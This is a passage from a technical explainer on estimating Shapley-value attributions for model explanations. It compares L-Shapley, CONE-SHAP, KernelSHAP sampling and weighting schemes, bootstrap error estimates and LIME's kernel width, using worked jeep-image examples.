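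If ε were 0.05, L-Shapley's average error would be at most 0.20 on the log-probability scale, equivalent to multiplying or dividing a probability by about 1.22. The error for an individual text could be larger, because the bound applies to the average over inputs. Chen and colleagues did not estimate ε for any of their datasets. Their proof also assumes that v comes from the true conditional probabilities given the words present, whereas their experiments replaced the missing words with padding. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining when a neighbourhood is large enough than as a numerical guarantee.

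### Four evaluations per word

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three text classifiers, allowing four model evaluations per word. This limited L-Shapley to r = 1, so it could account for each word's interactions with only the two words beside it. The regression version of C-Shapley could evaluate every run of up to four words. They masked the highest-scoring words in 1,000 test texts and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell.

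| Texts | Average length | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 326 words | Convolutional network reading words | L-Shapley best; C-Shapley, LIME and KernelSHAP slightly behind |
| AG News | 43 words | Convolutional network reading characters | L-Shapley and C-Shapley ahead of the rest |
| Yahoo! Answers | 108 words | LSTM | C-Shapley far ahead, then LIME; L-Shapley, KernelSHAP and sampled orderings poor |

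L-Shapley may have suited the IMDB model because that model's filters cover three words at a time, the same width as an L-Shapley neighbourhood at r = 1. The Yahoo model was an LSTM, which processes text in sequence and can carry information over long distances. Chen and colleagues suggest that L-Shapley did poorly on the Yahoo texts because the LSTM had learned to use fairly long runs of words.

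That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. C-Shapley's runs had at most four words, only one more than L-Shapley's neighbourhoods, and its regression also combined the results differently. KernelSHAP and sampled orderings did poorly on the same model although they let any words interact, but with so few evaluations, sampling error may have been their main problem. Testing L-Shapley at r = 2 or r = 3 would have shown whether the narrow neighbourhood was the problem, but would have taken 4 or 16 times as many evaluations.

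On images, L-Shapley at r = 1 would have needed nearly 16,000 evaluations to score individual pixels. This exceeded the budget, so Chen and colleagues tested only C-Shapley. They noted that L-Shapley becomes practical for small patches of an image. CONE-SHAP does something close to this with segments.

### The condition in CONE-SHAP's first theorem

Li and colleagues give a similar bound for CONE-SHAP, based on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. By their Theorem 1, if the mutual information between a segment and "any of its neighbors" is at most ε, the expected gap between the segment's CONE-SHAP score and its Shapley value is at most 2ε. This bound applies to the score CONE-SHAP would give if it used the whole neighbourhood without sampling.

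The printed condition is about the wrong segments. It requires a weak link between a segment and its neighbours, but that does not make it safe to ignore everything else. L-Shapley's condition limits dependence on features outside a subset of the neighbourhood, because the method may ignore those features.

For example, suppose a jeep's wheel and its roof rack do not touch and belong to different concepts. Hiding either one alone has no effect on the jeep logit, but hiding both lowers it by 1.0. The wheel's Shapley value is 0.5, but its neighbourhood score is 0 because the roof rack is not a neighbour. If the wheel's neighbours are unrelated to it, the printed condition holds with ε = 0, and the theorem wrongly implies there is no error.

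The authors may have meant to write "non-neighbours". This would be closer to L-Shapley's condition, and the 2ε would match L-Shapley's bound when S is the whole neighbourhood. But limiting the mutual information between pairs of segments would still not be enough, because in the coin-flip example the mutual information between the two features is zero and they still interact through the label.

Li, Dvornek and colleagues (2018) give a more suitable condition in *Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure*. Their method, C-SVE, scores regions of a brain scan and, like CONE-SHAP, measures the effect of missing regions. They prove that the neighbourhood score equals the Shapley value if the scored region is independent of everything outside its neighbourhood, given any subset of its neighbours, whether or not the label is also given.

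Neither that proof nor L-Shapley's applies directly to CONE-SHAP, because both use logarithms of conditional probabilities, while CONE-SHAP uses logits from images with segments hidden.

L-Shapley also removes everything outside the neighbourhood, whereas CONE-SHAP leaves it visible. Both give the same Shapley value when any units can interact, but they can err in opposite directions when interactions are restricted. In the earlier example of a jeep with three concepts, the wheels have a Shapley value of 0.30. If they can interact only with the body, they score 0.25 with the windows removed and 0.35 with the windows visible.

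Li and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the proofs of both their theorems, but the arXiv copy of their paper ends with the reference list.

### The limit as M grows

As M grows, the estimate from M draws of k neighbours converges, but usually to a value different from the score for the whole neighbourhood. This is contrary to Theorem 2 in the CONE-SHAP paper, which states that the estimate converges to that score.

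Suppose a segment has n neighbours, not counting itself. Let m̄_s be its average marginal contribution over all coalitions of exactly s neighbours. In CONE-SHAP, m̄_s is how much further the logit falls, on average, when the segment is hidden and s neighbours are already hidden.

One draw picks k of the n neighbours at random and calculates an exact Shapley value among them. This calculation gives each coalition size from 0 to k the same total weight, 1/(k + 1). A random coalition of size s from a random set of k neighbours is equally likely to be any coalition of size s from all n. The expected contribution at size s is therefore m̄_s, and the average over many draws approaches:

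$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{s=0}^{k}\bar m_s$$

The Shapley value for the whole neighbourhood uses every size up to n:

$$\phi_i^{N}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{s=0}^{n}\bar m_s$$

Let A be the mean of m̄_s over sizes 0 to k, and B its mean over sizes k + 1 to n. The gap between the neighbourhood's Shapley value and CONE-SHAP's limit is then:

$$\phi_i^{N}-A=\frac{n-k}{n+1}\,(B-A)$$

M does not appear in this expression. The gap disappears if k = n, or if the larger coalitions have the same average contribution as the smaller ones. A segment that always lowers the logit by the same amount meets the second condition. Theorem 2 is correct in these cases but not in general. If the paper's k includes the scored segment, the largest coalition has k − 1 neighbours and the gap is usually wider.

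The direction of the error depends on how the segments interact. If segments can substitute for each other, a segment's contribution tends to grow as more of its neighbours are hidden, and CONE-SHAP's limit is too low. If the model needs several segments together, hiding one may cause most of the damage, so that hiding the next adds little, and the limit is too high.

The formula also shows that the target in the CONE-SHAP sweep over k changed from the mean of m̄₀ and m̄₁ at k = 1 to the mean of m̄₀ through m̄₅ at k = 5. To separate this change from the reduction in noise, an analyst could repeat the k = 1 test with enough draws to make the noise negligible.

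### One important neighbour among nine

Suppose a segment has nine neighbours, and hiding it lowers the logit by 1.0 only if one particular neighbour is also hidden. In a random ordering of the ten segments, that neighbour comes before the segment half of the time, so the segment's Shapley value is 0.5.

With k = 5 and M = 1, the draw includes the important neighbour with probability 5/9. The score is 0.5 if it does and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 0.278 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Averaging over 25 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, but the mean stays at 0.278.

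| k | Mean score for any M | Standard deviation, M = 1 | Standard deviation, M = 25 | Evaluations per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0.047 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.278 | 0.248 | 0.050 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.389 | 0.208 | 0.042 | 256 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |

Among the settings that leave out some neighbours, k = 1 has the smallest spread but the least accurate mean, so an analyst who chose k by comparing repeated runs could easily pick it. Extra draws are also a poor use of evaluations here, because 25 draws at k = 5 take 1,600, more than the 1,024 needed for the exact answer.

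The opposite interaction makes the estimate too high. If hiding either the segment or its important neighbour lowers the logit by 1.0, and hiding both lowers it no further, the Shapley value is again 0.5, but CONE-SHAP's mean at k = 5 is 0.722.

An analyst can check for this problem without extra evaluations by averaging the marginal contributions for each coalition size. In the original example, the averages for sizes 0 to 5 are 0, 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 and 0.56. They are still rising at the largest size, which suggests that the score depends on k.

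A more direct check is to calculate exact values for a few segments whose neighbourhoods are small enough. *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (2022) also measures an estimate's error against exact Shapley values.

### Four wheels and a window

The value of k can also change the order of concepts. Suppose an image of a jeep has four wheel segments and one window segment. Hiding wheels lowers the logit only when all four are hidden, and then by 1.0. Hiding the window always lowers it by 0.2. Each wheel's only neighbours are the other three wheels.

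With k = 1 or k = 2, each draw includes the scored wheel and at most two others, so no draw can hide all four wheels and every wheel scores 0. With k = 3, each draw includes the other three wheels, and by symmetry each wheel scores a quarter of the total effect.

| k | Each wheel | Window | More important concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | Window |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | Window |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Wheels |

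No row has sampling error, so repeated runs always put the window first at k = 2 and the wheels first at k = 3. A stability test would give a perfect result in both cases. At each k, the order is the same whether the concept score is the average over segments, as in CONE-SHAP's class explanations, or the sum, as in its explanations of single images. With sums, the wheels' score changes even more, from 0 to 1.0.

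Averaging by coalition size would not reveal the problem at k = 2. The averages for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are all 0, so nothing suggests that the next size will be different.

Neighbours that have no effect can increase the k needed for this change. Suppose each wheel has five neighbours: the other three wheels, the road and the bumper, and that the road and bumper don't interact with the wheels. At k = 3, only one draw in ten includes all three of the other wheels, so the mean wheel score is 0.025. It rises to 0.10 at k = 4 and reaches 0.25 only at k = 5. A value of k that is large enough for one segment can therefore be too small for another in the same image.

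### Sampling the whole neighbourhood

An analyst can avoid the fixed-k gap by sampling orderings of the whole neighbourhood. This gives every coalition size from 0 to n the same weight, so the average approaches the Shapley value for that neighbourhood, though it still ignores segments outside the neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues suggested this approach for L-Shapley when a neighbourhood is too large for an exact calculation.

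Sampling orderings would work much better in the example with nine neighbours. Each ordering takes two evaluations, one with the scored segment visible and one with it hidden, and gives 0 or 1.0 with equal probability. The 64 evaluations in one CONE-SHAP draw at k = 5 would be enough for 32 orderings, whose average would have an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Sampling orderings would compare less favourably for a segment with a constant effect, since CONE-SHAP scores such a segment correctly with a single draw.

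Another solution is to sample coalitions of every size, whereas CONE-SHAP draws none larger than k. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) introduces Stratified SVARM, which groups all coalitions by size. It also samples the values of coalitions directly, so one evaluation can update the estimates for several players.

Li, Dvornek and colleagues sampled orderings in a study that used neural networks to distinguish children with autism from other children by their brain scans. They divided the brain into 116 regions. In one method, C-SVE, a region's neighbours are the regions whose activity has an above-average correlation with its own. A second method, H-SVE, divides the regions into ten separate communities and allows interactions only within each community.

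The researchers report that the rankings from both methods became stable with 1,000 samples. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 regions, but the Spearman correlation between their full rankings was only 0.58. More samples would probably not have removed much of this difference. The choice of neighbours may not explain all of it, because the two methods also define the value of a coalition slightly differently.

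A test based on removing important regions barely distinguished the methods. The researchers corrupted the highest-ranked regions that together made up half the total positive score. The average predicted probability fell by 0.720 for C-SVE and 0.693 for H-SVE, and accuracy fell by 0.714 for both.

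## KernelSHAP and the number of sampled coalitions

KernelSHAP allows interactions between all concepts, so it avoids the gap that a small neighbourhood creates. But it usually evaluates only some of the coalitions, so its scores contain sampling error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of coalitions sampled. Other ways of making the scores repeatable, such as always using the same coalitions or condensing the background data, can change what KernelSHAP estimates. With about 11 concepts or fewer, an analyst can usually remove the sampling error by evaluating every coalition.

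### A regression on coalitions

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in the same 2017 paper as SHAP. The method looks for one score per concept such that the scores in each coalition add up, as nearly as possible, to the coalition's value. For a set N of n concepts, it minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N} w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

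The scores must also add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the prediction for the full input and the prediction with every concept absent. If the regression includes every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The units can be table columns, pixels or concepts. To score concepts in an image, the analyst shows or hides all the segments of a concept together. Each concept's score depends on every evaluated coalition.

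The weights w(s), called the Shapley kernel, are largest for very small and very large coalitions. These coalitions come closest to showing what a concept does on its own or what the model loses without it. With ten concepts, the weights are:

| Concepts in the coalition | Number of coalitions | Weight of each, relative to size 5 | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 70 | 39% |
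| 2 or 8 | 90 | 8.75 | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 1.25 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 1 | 7% |

In the earlier jeep example with three concepts, the six coalitions between the empty and full sets all have the same weight. The regression over all six gives the exact Shapley values, which are 0.30 for the wheels, 0.20 for the windows and 0.40 for the body. If a random sample instead contains only "wheels alone" (0.20) and "body alone" (0.30), the regression gives 0.20 for the wheels and 0.30 for the body. The constraint on the total then leaves 0.40 for the windows, which moves them from least important to most important.

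The basic sampling version first picks a coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then picks a random coalition of that size. Each draw counts equally in the regression because coalitions with large weights are already drawn more often.

The official SHAP software instead works through coalitions in layers, according to *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023). Layer 1 contains the coalitions with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. The software evaluates whole layers in order while the budget allows and the next layer has enough weight to justify it, then samples at random from all the remaining layers. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, it evaluates all 30 in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. It then samples 960 of the remaining 32,526, although 960 would have been enough to evaluate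 all 910 in layer 3.

### How the error shrinks

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that the errors of the basic version of KernelSHAP approach a normal distribution as the number m of independently sampled coalitions grows. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/√m, as it is for random orderings. Their result also gives the constant for each score, which depends on how badly a sum of scores fits the coalition values.

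They tested the formula on an invented four-player game, using samples of 256 to 65,536 coalitions and repeating each estimate 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates closely matched the formula even at 256 coalitions. The average error was close to zero, although the estimator is not strictly unbiased because a random sample can contain too few different coalitions to determine the scores.

A game with four players has only 14 coalitions other than the empty and full sets, so a sample of 256 contains each one about 18 times on average. The test confirms the mathematics, but an analyst would evaluate all 14. In the 1/√m rule, m is the number of draws, including repeats, whereas the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of different coalitions.

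### Paired sampling

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other concepts. In the jeep example, this would add "windows and body" (0.50) and "wheels and windows" (0.40) to the two coalitions in the bad sample. The wheels raise the score by 0.20 when added first and by 0.40 when added last, an average of 0.30. The body's average is 0.40, which leaves 0.20 for the windows, so the two extra evaluations make all three scores exact.

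Mayer and Wüthrich proved that this always happens when concepts interact only in pairs. The jeep example has no interactions of order three or more, which are joint effects that no combination of single and pairwise effects can reproduce. In such cases, KernelSHAP for n concepts needs only n − 1 coalitions that together determine the scores, plus their complements. Ten concepts would take 18 evaluations, or 20 with the empty and full coalitions, instead of 1,024. One random ordering of the concepts and its reverse also give the exact answer in such cases.

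An analyst can test the condition by computing the scores from different sets of pairs. If the results differ, higher-order interactions are present. Agreement between a few sets suggests that there are none, but only agreement across all possible sets would prove it.

The earlier example of four wheels breaks the condition, because the jeep logit falls only when all four are hidden. One ordering and its reverse give 0.5 to the first and last wheels and 0 to the two in the middle, but each wheel should get 0.25. The total of 1.0 is still correct. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that orderings always give the correct total for a group of units that does not interact with anything outside it. Grouping the wheels into one concept would therefore remove this error. KernelSHAP does not guarantee correct group totals, even with paired sampling.

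Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that m pairs never have a larger asymptotic error than m single coalitions. However, m pairs take 2m evaluations, so the proof does not show that pairing is better for the same budget. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP*, compared the two approaches using the same number of distinct coalitions and found that pairing was more accurate on a simulated model with ten features.

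Comparisons between KernelSHAP and orderings also depend on whether error is measured per sample or per evaluation. In a test with ten players, Mayer and Wüthrich found that paired orderings had a smaller error per sample. But each pair of orderings took about 20 evaluations, while a pair of coalitions took two. After they adjusted for this difference, KernelSHAP was more efficient.

### Weighting the sampled coalitions

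In basic KernelSHAP, a coalition that appears three times in the sample counts three times in the regression. These counts are random, so they add noise even though the model's output for each coalition is fixed. A sample that contains every coalition can still give inexact scores if some appear too often.

Olsen and Jullum found that using the kernel weights directly worked poorly unless the sample contained nearly all the coalitions. A small sample includes most of the coalitions with one concept but only a few of those with five. Each sampled coalition of five therefore has to represent many that are missing, and the raw kernel weight does not account for this.

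Their recommended method, "paired c-kernel", divides each weight by the probability that the coalition appears in the sample at least once. If p is the probability of drawing a particular coalition and L is the number of coalitions drawn, including repeats and complements, the new weight is proportional to:

$$\frac{2p}{1-(1-2p)^{L/2}}$$

For ten concepts and L = 200, a given coalition of one concept has about a 98% chance of appearing, while a given coalition of five has about a 5% chance. The correction reduces the ratio between their weights from 70 to about 3.9.

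Olsen and Jullum tested the method on two simulated datasets and on a random forest that predicts the quality of red wine from 11 chemical measurements. They calculated reference scores from all coalitions, then measured the average absolute error of scores from smaller samples. As a rough guide to the size of a typical score, the table also shows the average distance between a prediction and the baseline, divided by the number of features.

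| Model | Features | All coalitions | Coalitions used | Average error | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, simulated data | 10 | 1,024 | 300–500 | 0.01–0.1 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Linear model, simulated data | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000–300,000 | 0.003–0.01 | 0.73–0.76 |
| Random forest, wine data | 11 | 2,048 | About 800 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Random forest, wine data | 11 | 2,048 | About 1,600 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

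The range for the linear model is wide partly because strongly correlated features needed more coalitions. On the wine data, the new method needed 625 coalitions to match the accuracy of ordinary paired sampling with 1,000, and 400 to match unpaired sampling with 1,000. The method reduces sampling error without changing the values being estimated, since its weights approach the correct kernel weights as the sample grows. The tests used table columns, so the reduction in coalitions could differ for image concepts.

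One of the other methods did change the target. It added coalitions in order of size, starting with the smallest and largest, but used a correction designed for random draws. On the ten-feature model, it was very accurate with small budgets, but its error rose sharply once it went beyond coalitions of three features and their complements. Its weights were still wrong after it had evaluated every coalition. Replacing the number of coalitions with the expected number of random draws needed to collect them fixed the problem.

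### Choosing the coalitions in a fixed order

Kelodjou and colleagues wanted to make KernelSHAP fully repeatable. Their method, ST-SHAP, evaluates every coalition in each layer until the budget cannot cover the next layer, and samples only from that one. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it evaluates layers 1 to 3 in full and then samples 50 of the 2,730 coalitions in layer 4. If the budget exactly covers a whole number of layers, the method does no random sampling.

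The researchers explained ten predictions from each of eight datasets, repeating each explanation 20 times and keeping the four most important features each time. They measured stability as the Jaccard overlap of all 20 sets. For one prediction about dry beans, KernelSHAP scored 0.74 with a budget of 200. ST-SHAP scored 1.00 whenever it used only complete layers, which happened at budgets of 26, 182 and 754 on housing data with 13 features. The number of evaluations needed to complete a layer grows quickly with the number of features. For a spam dataset with 57 features, completing the first three layers takes 61,826 evaluations.

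The cheapest version uses layer 1 alone, which takes 2n evaluations. Kelodjou and colleagues derived a formula for its scores:

$$\phi_j=\tilde\phi_j+\frac1n\Big(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde\phi_i\Big)$$

$$\tilde\phi_j=\tfrac12\big[v(\{j\})-v(\emptyset)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})\big]$$

The first step averages the effect of adding a concept to an empty input and the effect of removing it from the full input. The second divides the rest of the total equally among the concepts.

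This version has no sampling error, but it doesn't generally compute the Shapley value. Layer 1 consists entirely of complementary pairs, so by Mayer and Wüthrich's result its scores are exact if concepts interact only in pairs. If there are higher-order interactions, the formula misses their effects in coalitions of intermediate size.

Suppose a classifier gives a jeep score of 1 if it sees the wheels and at least one of the windows, body and road, or if it sees those three without the wheels. Otherwise the score is 0. No concept alone gives a score of 1, and removing any one concept from the full image leaves the score at 1, so layer 1 gives all four concepts 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.50 for the wheels and 0.17 for each of the others. Repeated runs using only layer 1 would give identical scores, but those scores would not show that the wheels matter most.

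Layer 1 can also assign a nonzero score to a concept that has no effect. If the image also contained sky, which never changed the score, each of the five concepts would receive 0.20, even though the sky's Shapley value is 0. Kelodjou and colleagues proved that layer-1 scores satisfy three of the four conditions that define the Shapley value. The exception is the condition that a unit with no effect must score zero.

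The researchers also compared layer-1 scores with exact SHAP values on five datasets, using a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest and a neural network. The table shows the average results. An R² of 1 means the scores match exactly, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than giving every feature the same score.

| Dataset | Kendall: SVM, forest, network | R²: SVM, forest, network |
|---|---|---|
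| Housing | 0.95, 0.91, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Films | 1.00, 0.89, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.95 |
| Income | 0.70, 0.68, 0.87 | 1.00, 0.65, 0.41 |
| Dry beans | 0.86, 0.75, 0.84 | −0.07, 0.74, 0.75 |
| Credit cards | 0.84, 0.64, 0.79 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.81 |

Kelodjou and colleagues describe the feature ranks as almost the same, which is fair for the housing data and most of the film results. The description doesn't fit the random forest on credit-card data, where a Kendall correlation of 0.64 means that about 18% of feature pairs were in the opposite order. The credit-card averages cover only ten predictions. Layer 1 seems best suited to quick screening, with its results checked against exact values for a few inputs.

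The paper also reports that ST-SHAP fits the model about as well as KernelSHAP, but it measured the fit on the same coalitions that each method used for its regression. Small budgets often gave a good fit because they contained only the simplest coalitions, so a good fit does not show that the importance scores are close to the Shapley values.

### Sampling the background data

When absent features take values from real examples, the choice of examples is a second source of randomness. Hwang and colleagues studied this effect using four tabular datasets and five types of model. They explained each prediction five times with different background samples, usually of 100 examples, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare. KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition on the three datasets with ten or fewer features.

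The table shows how often two runs selected different sets of top-three features. The model was a transformer. The background examples came from a random sample unless the run used the full training set.

| Dataset | Features | Coalitions evaluated | Background examples | Pairs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 10 | All | 100 | 49% |
| Consumer credit | 10 | All | 1,600 | 19% |
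| Diabetes | 8 | All | 100 | 30% |
| Diabetes | 8 | All | All 313 | 0% |
| German credit | 16 | 1,024 of 65,536 | 100 | 28% |
| German credit | 16 | 1,024 of 65,536 | All 790 | About 9–13% |

The last row covers two types of neural network and three sampling methods. With the full training set as background, the remaining differences presumably come from sampling coalitions. For the diabetes data, no coalitions are left to sample, and the differences disappear.

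On the consumer-credit data, even the most important feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs with 100 background examples. CTE, a sampling method that chooses examples to match the overall distribution of the data, reduced this only to 32%. The equivalent figures for the two smaller datasets were between 4% and 8%.

A larger background requires much more computation. With 1,024 coalitions, 100 background examples require 102,400 model evaluations per explanation, and 1,600 require about 1.6 million. For the consumer-credit data, explaining 9,000 predictions once with 100 background examples took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

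In the earlier example, condensing the background into K-means cluster centres made the scores more repeatable but changed the quantity they estimated. Hwang and colleagues measured this change against a reference that used the full training data and the same coalition budget. On the consumer-credit data, the average distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 for random samples. The neural-network comparisons also include small differences between separate model runs, but the same pattern appeared for a decision tree, which had no such differences.

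*RelShap* gives a loan example in which the exact scores change depending on which combinations of feature values are allowed. Standard SHAP combined an applicant's age with other people's life stages, producing impossible combinations such as a 35-year-old classed as "older". When *RelShap* allowed only combinations consistent with the data, the score for life stage fell from 0.23 to 0, and age became the most important feature. Both calculations used every coalition and every background example, so sampling did not cause the difference.

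For image concepts, a fixed filler colour such as grey removes the randomness of background sampling, but repeated runs would not show whether another colour would change the ranking.

### Estimating the error from one run

Repeating a whole explanation many times often takes too much computation, but an analyst can estimate the sampling error from a single run. One option is to estimate the standard deviations in Mayer and Wüthrich's formula from the sampled coalitions. Another is the bootstrap, which resamples the coalitions that the model has already evaluated a few hundred times and refits the regression each time. The spread of the resulting scores estimates the sampling error without new model evaluations.

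The ordinary bootstrap draws with replacement, as if the supply of coalitions were unlimited. This becomes a problem when the sample includes a large share of all possible coalitions. If an analyst has evaluated every coalition, the sampling error is zero, but the ordinary bootstrap still produces different scores from one resample to the next.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) avoids this by sampling each coalition at most once. The method first calculates how many coalitions of each size to use, favouring sizes with large kernel weights. It then selects coalitions at random within each size and divides each coalition's weight by its probability of selection.

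The accompanying "Symmetric bootstrap" includes each selected coalition zero, one or two times, with probabilities (1 − f)/2, f and (1 − f)/2, where f is the fraction of coalitions of a given size that the sample contains. For a sample of 20 out of 40, each bootstrap sample leaves out five coalitions, includes ten once and five twice. When f = 1, every coalition appears once and the estimated error is zero, as it should be.

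Aanes tested the method on life-expectancy data by comparing the bootstrap estimates with the actual spread over 300 runs. The comparison included both the Doubled half bootstrap, which is an older method for sampling without replacement, and the bootstrap built into shapr, an R package for calculating Shapley values.

| Bootstrap | 5 features, 16 of 32 coalitions | 16 features, 402 of 65,536 coalitions |
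|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Sometimes slightly too low | Close to the actual spread |
| Doubled half | Poor | Close to the actual spread |
| shapr | Sometimes slightly too high | Too low for most features |

In the smaller test, about 50 of every 300 Doubled half bootstrap samples and 16 of every 300 Symmetric bootstrap samples contained too few different coalitions to determine the scores. The new way of selecting coalitions was about as accurate as shapr's, so the main benefit was a better estimate of the error. The evidence comes from one dataset and simple models that were very quick to evaluate.

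A bootstrap cannot detect error in the quantity being estimated. If an analyst uses only layer 1, the Symmetric bootstrap would give an error estimate of zero because the sample contains every coalition in that layer. It would also not measure the effect of a condensed background, since every bootstrap sample uses the same background.

An analyst can use error estimates to decide when to stop sampling. The shapr package can add coalitions in batches until the results meet a convergence criterion. An analyst could also set a target standard error in advance. If 500 coalitions give a standard error of 0.02 and the target is 0.005, the square-root rule implies a sample of about 8,000.

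To rank two concepts, the rule should use the standard error of the difference between their scores. The scores must add up to a fixed total, so an error that raises one tends to lower another. In one of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples, ignoring this correlation would make the standard error of a difference about 18% too low.

### When to evaluate every coalition

Twelve concepts form only 4,096 coalitions, so evaluating all of them would take about half as many evaluations as the estimated 8,000 samples and leave no error from sampling coalitions. The ultrasound method LCE does this for its small set of concepts.

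Kelodjou and colleagues give KernelSHAP's recommended budget as 2n + 2,048 coalitions. When n, the number of concepts, is at most 11, this budget covers every coalition, so there is little reason to sample fewer unless each evaluation is unusually slow. Full enumeration takes about twice the recommended budget for 12 concepts and about 16 times the budget for 15.

To collect every coalition, it is better to list them directly than to sample them at random, which is slow. Olsen and Jullum found that collecting all 126 coalitions of seven features, excluding the empty and full sets, took 1,233 random draws on average. For 20 features, it took about 81 million.

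Grouping segments into concepts can make enumeration possible for an image with too many segments to enumerate individually. Thirteen concepts form 8,192 coalitions, fewer than the 9,280 evaluations CONE-SHAP takes to score 145 segments at M = 1 and k = 5. The two approaches measure different things, because enumerating concepts means hiding all the segments of a concept together. In the example of four wheels and a window, enumeration would score the wheels 1.0 and the window 0.2, and it doesn't require choosing k.

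## LIME, the number of perturbed samples and the kernel width

LIME scores the segments of an image by hiding random sets of them and fitting a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs. The analyst sets the weights through the kernel width, which controls how much the fit depends on images close to the original. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression, but with weights that make the scores approach Shapley values. Taking more samples reduces the noise in LIME's scores, but the values they approach depend on the kernel width. If the kernel is very narrow, the scores can be so noisy that the list of important segments changes between runs even with thousands of samples.

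### How LIME explains an image

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the steps of the image version, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) still describes the method in their terms:

1. Cut the image into segments.
2. Create new images by switching each segment on or off with equal probability. By default, the segment's average colour fills the space when it is off.
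3. Run the model on each new image and record the output, such as the probability of "jeep".
4. Give each new image a weight, which is smaller when more segments are off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the segments that are on. Each segment's coefficient is its score.

The default is 1,000 new images, and users usually look at the five segments with the highest positive scores. The default weight of an image with s of its d segments hidden is:

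$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad D=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{s}{d}}$$

D is the cosine distance from the original image, which runs from 0 when every segment is visible to 1 when none is. The kernel width is ν, and its default is 0.25. For an image with 20 segments, the weights at two widths are:

| Hidden segments | Weight at width 0.25 | Weight at width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
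| 5 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.000004 |

Switching segments at random rarely produces images close to the original. About 74% of the new images have between 8 and 12 segments hidden, and only 2% have five or fewer hidden. The weights of 1,000 images therefore add up to about 500 at a kernel width of 0.25, but only about 50 at a width of 0.1.

The linear model minimises a weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients:

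$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,(y_i-\beta^\top z_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here y_i is the model's output for image i, z_i lists which segments are on, and β contains the scores and an intercept. This is ridge regression, and the default penalty λ is 1. The penalty pulls every score towards zero. It has little effect when the weights add up to several hundred, but it can dominate when they are tiny.

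### The values the scores approach

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, without the penalty, LIME's scores converge to a "limit explanation" as the number of samples grows. This limit, the quantity LIME estimates, depends on the model, the image, the segmentation, the filler and the kernel width, but not on the number of samples.

The theorem is little help in choosing a sample size because its bound is so large. The bound grows in proportion to d⁷e^(4/ν²), and for one of the paper's example images, which has 72 segments, that factor is about 10⁴⁰ at the default width. Far fewer samples can be enough in practice. In a test on a handwritten digit, five runs of 1,000 samples gave scores close to the predicted limits.

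The model in that test was a detector that returned 1 only if every pixel in a chosen shape was bright. If the shape crossed p segments, each segment scored about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.5 for two segments and 0.125 for four. The sum of the scores therefore fell from about 1 with two segments to 0.5 with four, although the detector had not changed. Shapley values would have added up to 1 in both cases.

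These scores are close to their limit as the kernel width grows, where every combination of segments has the same weight. In that limit, a segment's score is its Banzhaf value, which is the model's average output with the segment visible minus its average output with the segment hidden. With a very narrow kernel, the fit depends mostly on images with one hidden segment, so each score approaches the effect of hiding that segment alone.

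The choice of width can change the order of the segments. Suppose an image has three segments: a front wheel, a rear wheel and a window. Hiding one wheel has no effect on the jeep logit, hiding both lowers it by 1.0, and hiding the window always lowers it by 0.3. There are only eight possible images, so the limit scores can come from an exact calculation with no sampling and no penalty:

| Kernel width | Each wheel | Window | Highest score |
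|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | Window |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | Window |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | Wheels |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.30 | Wheels |

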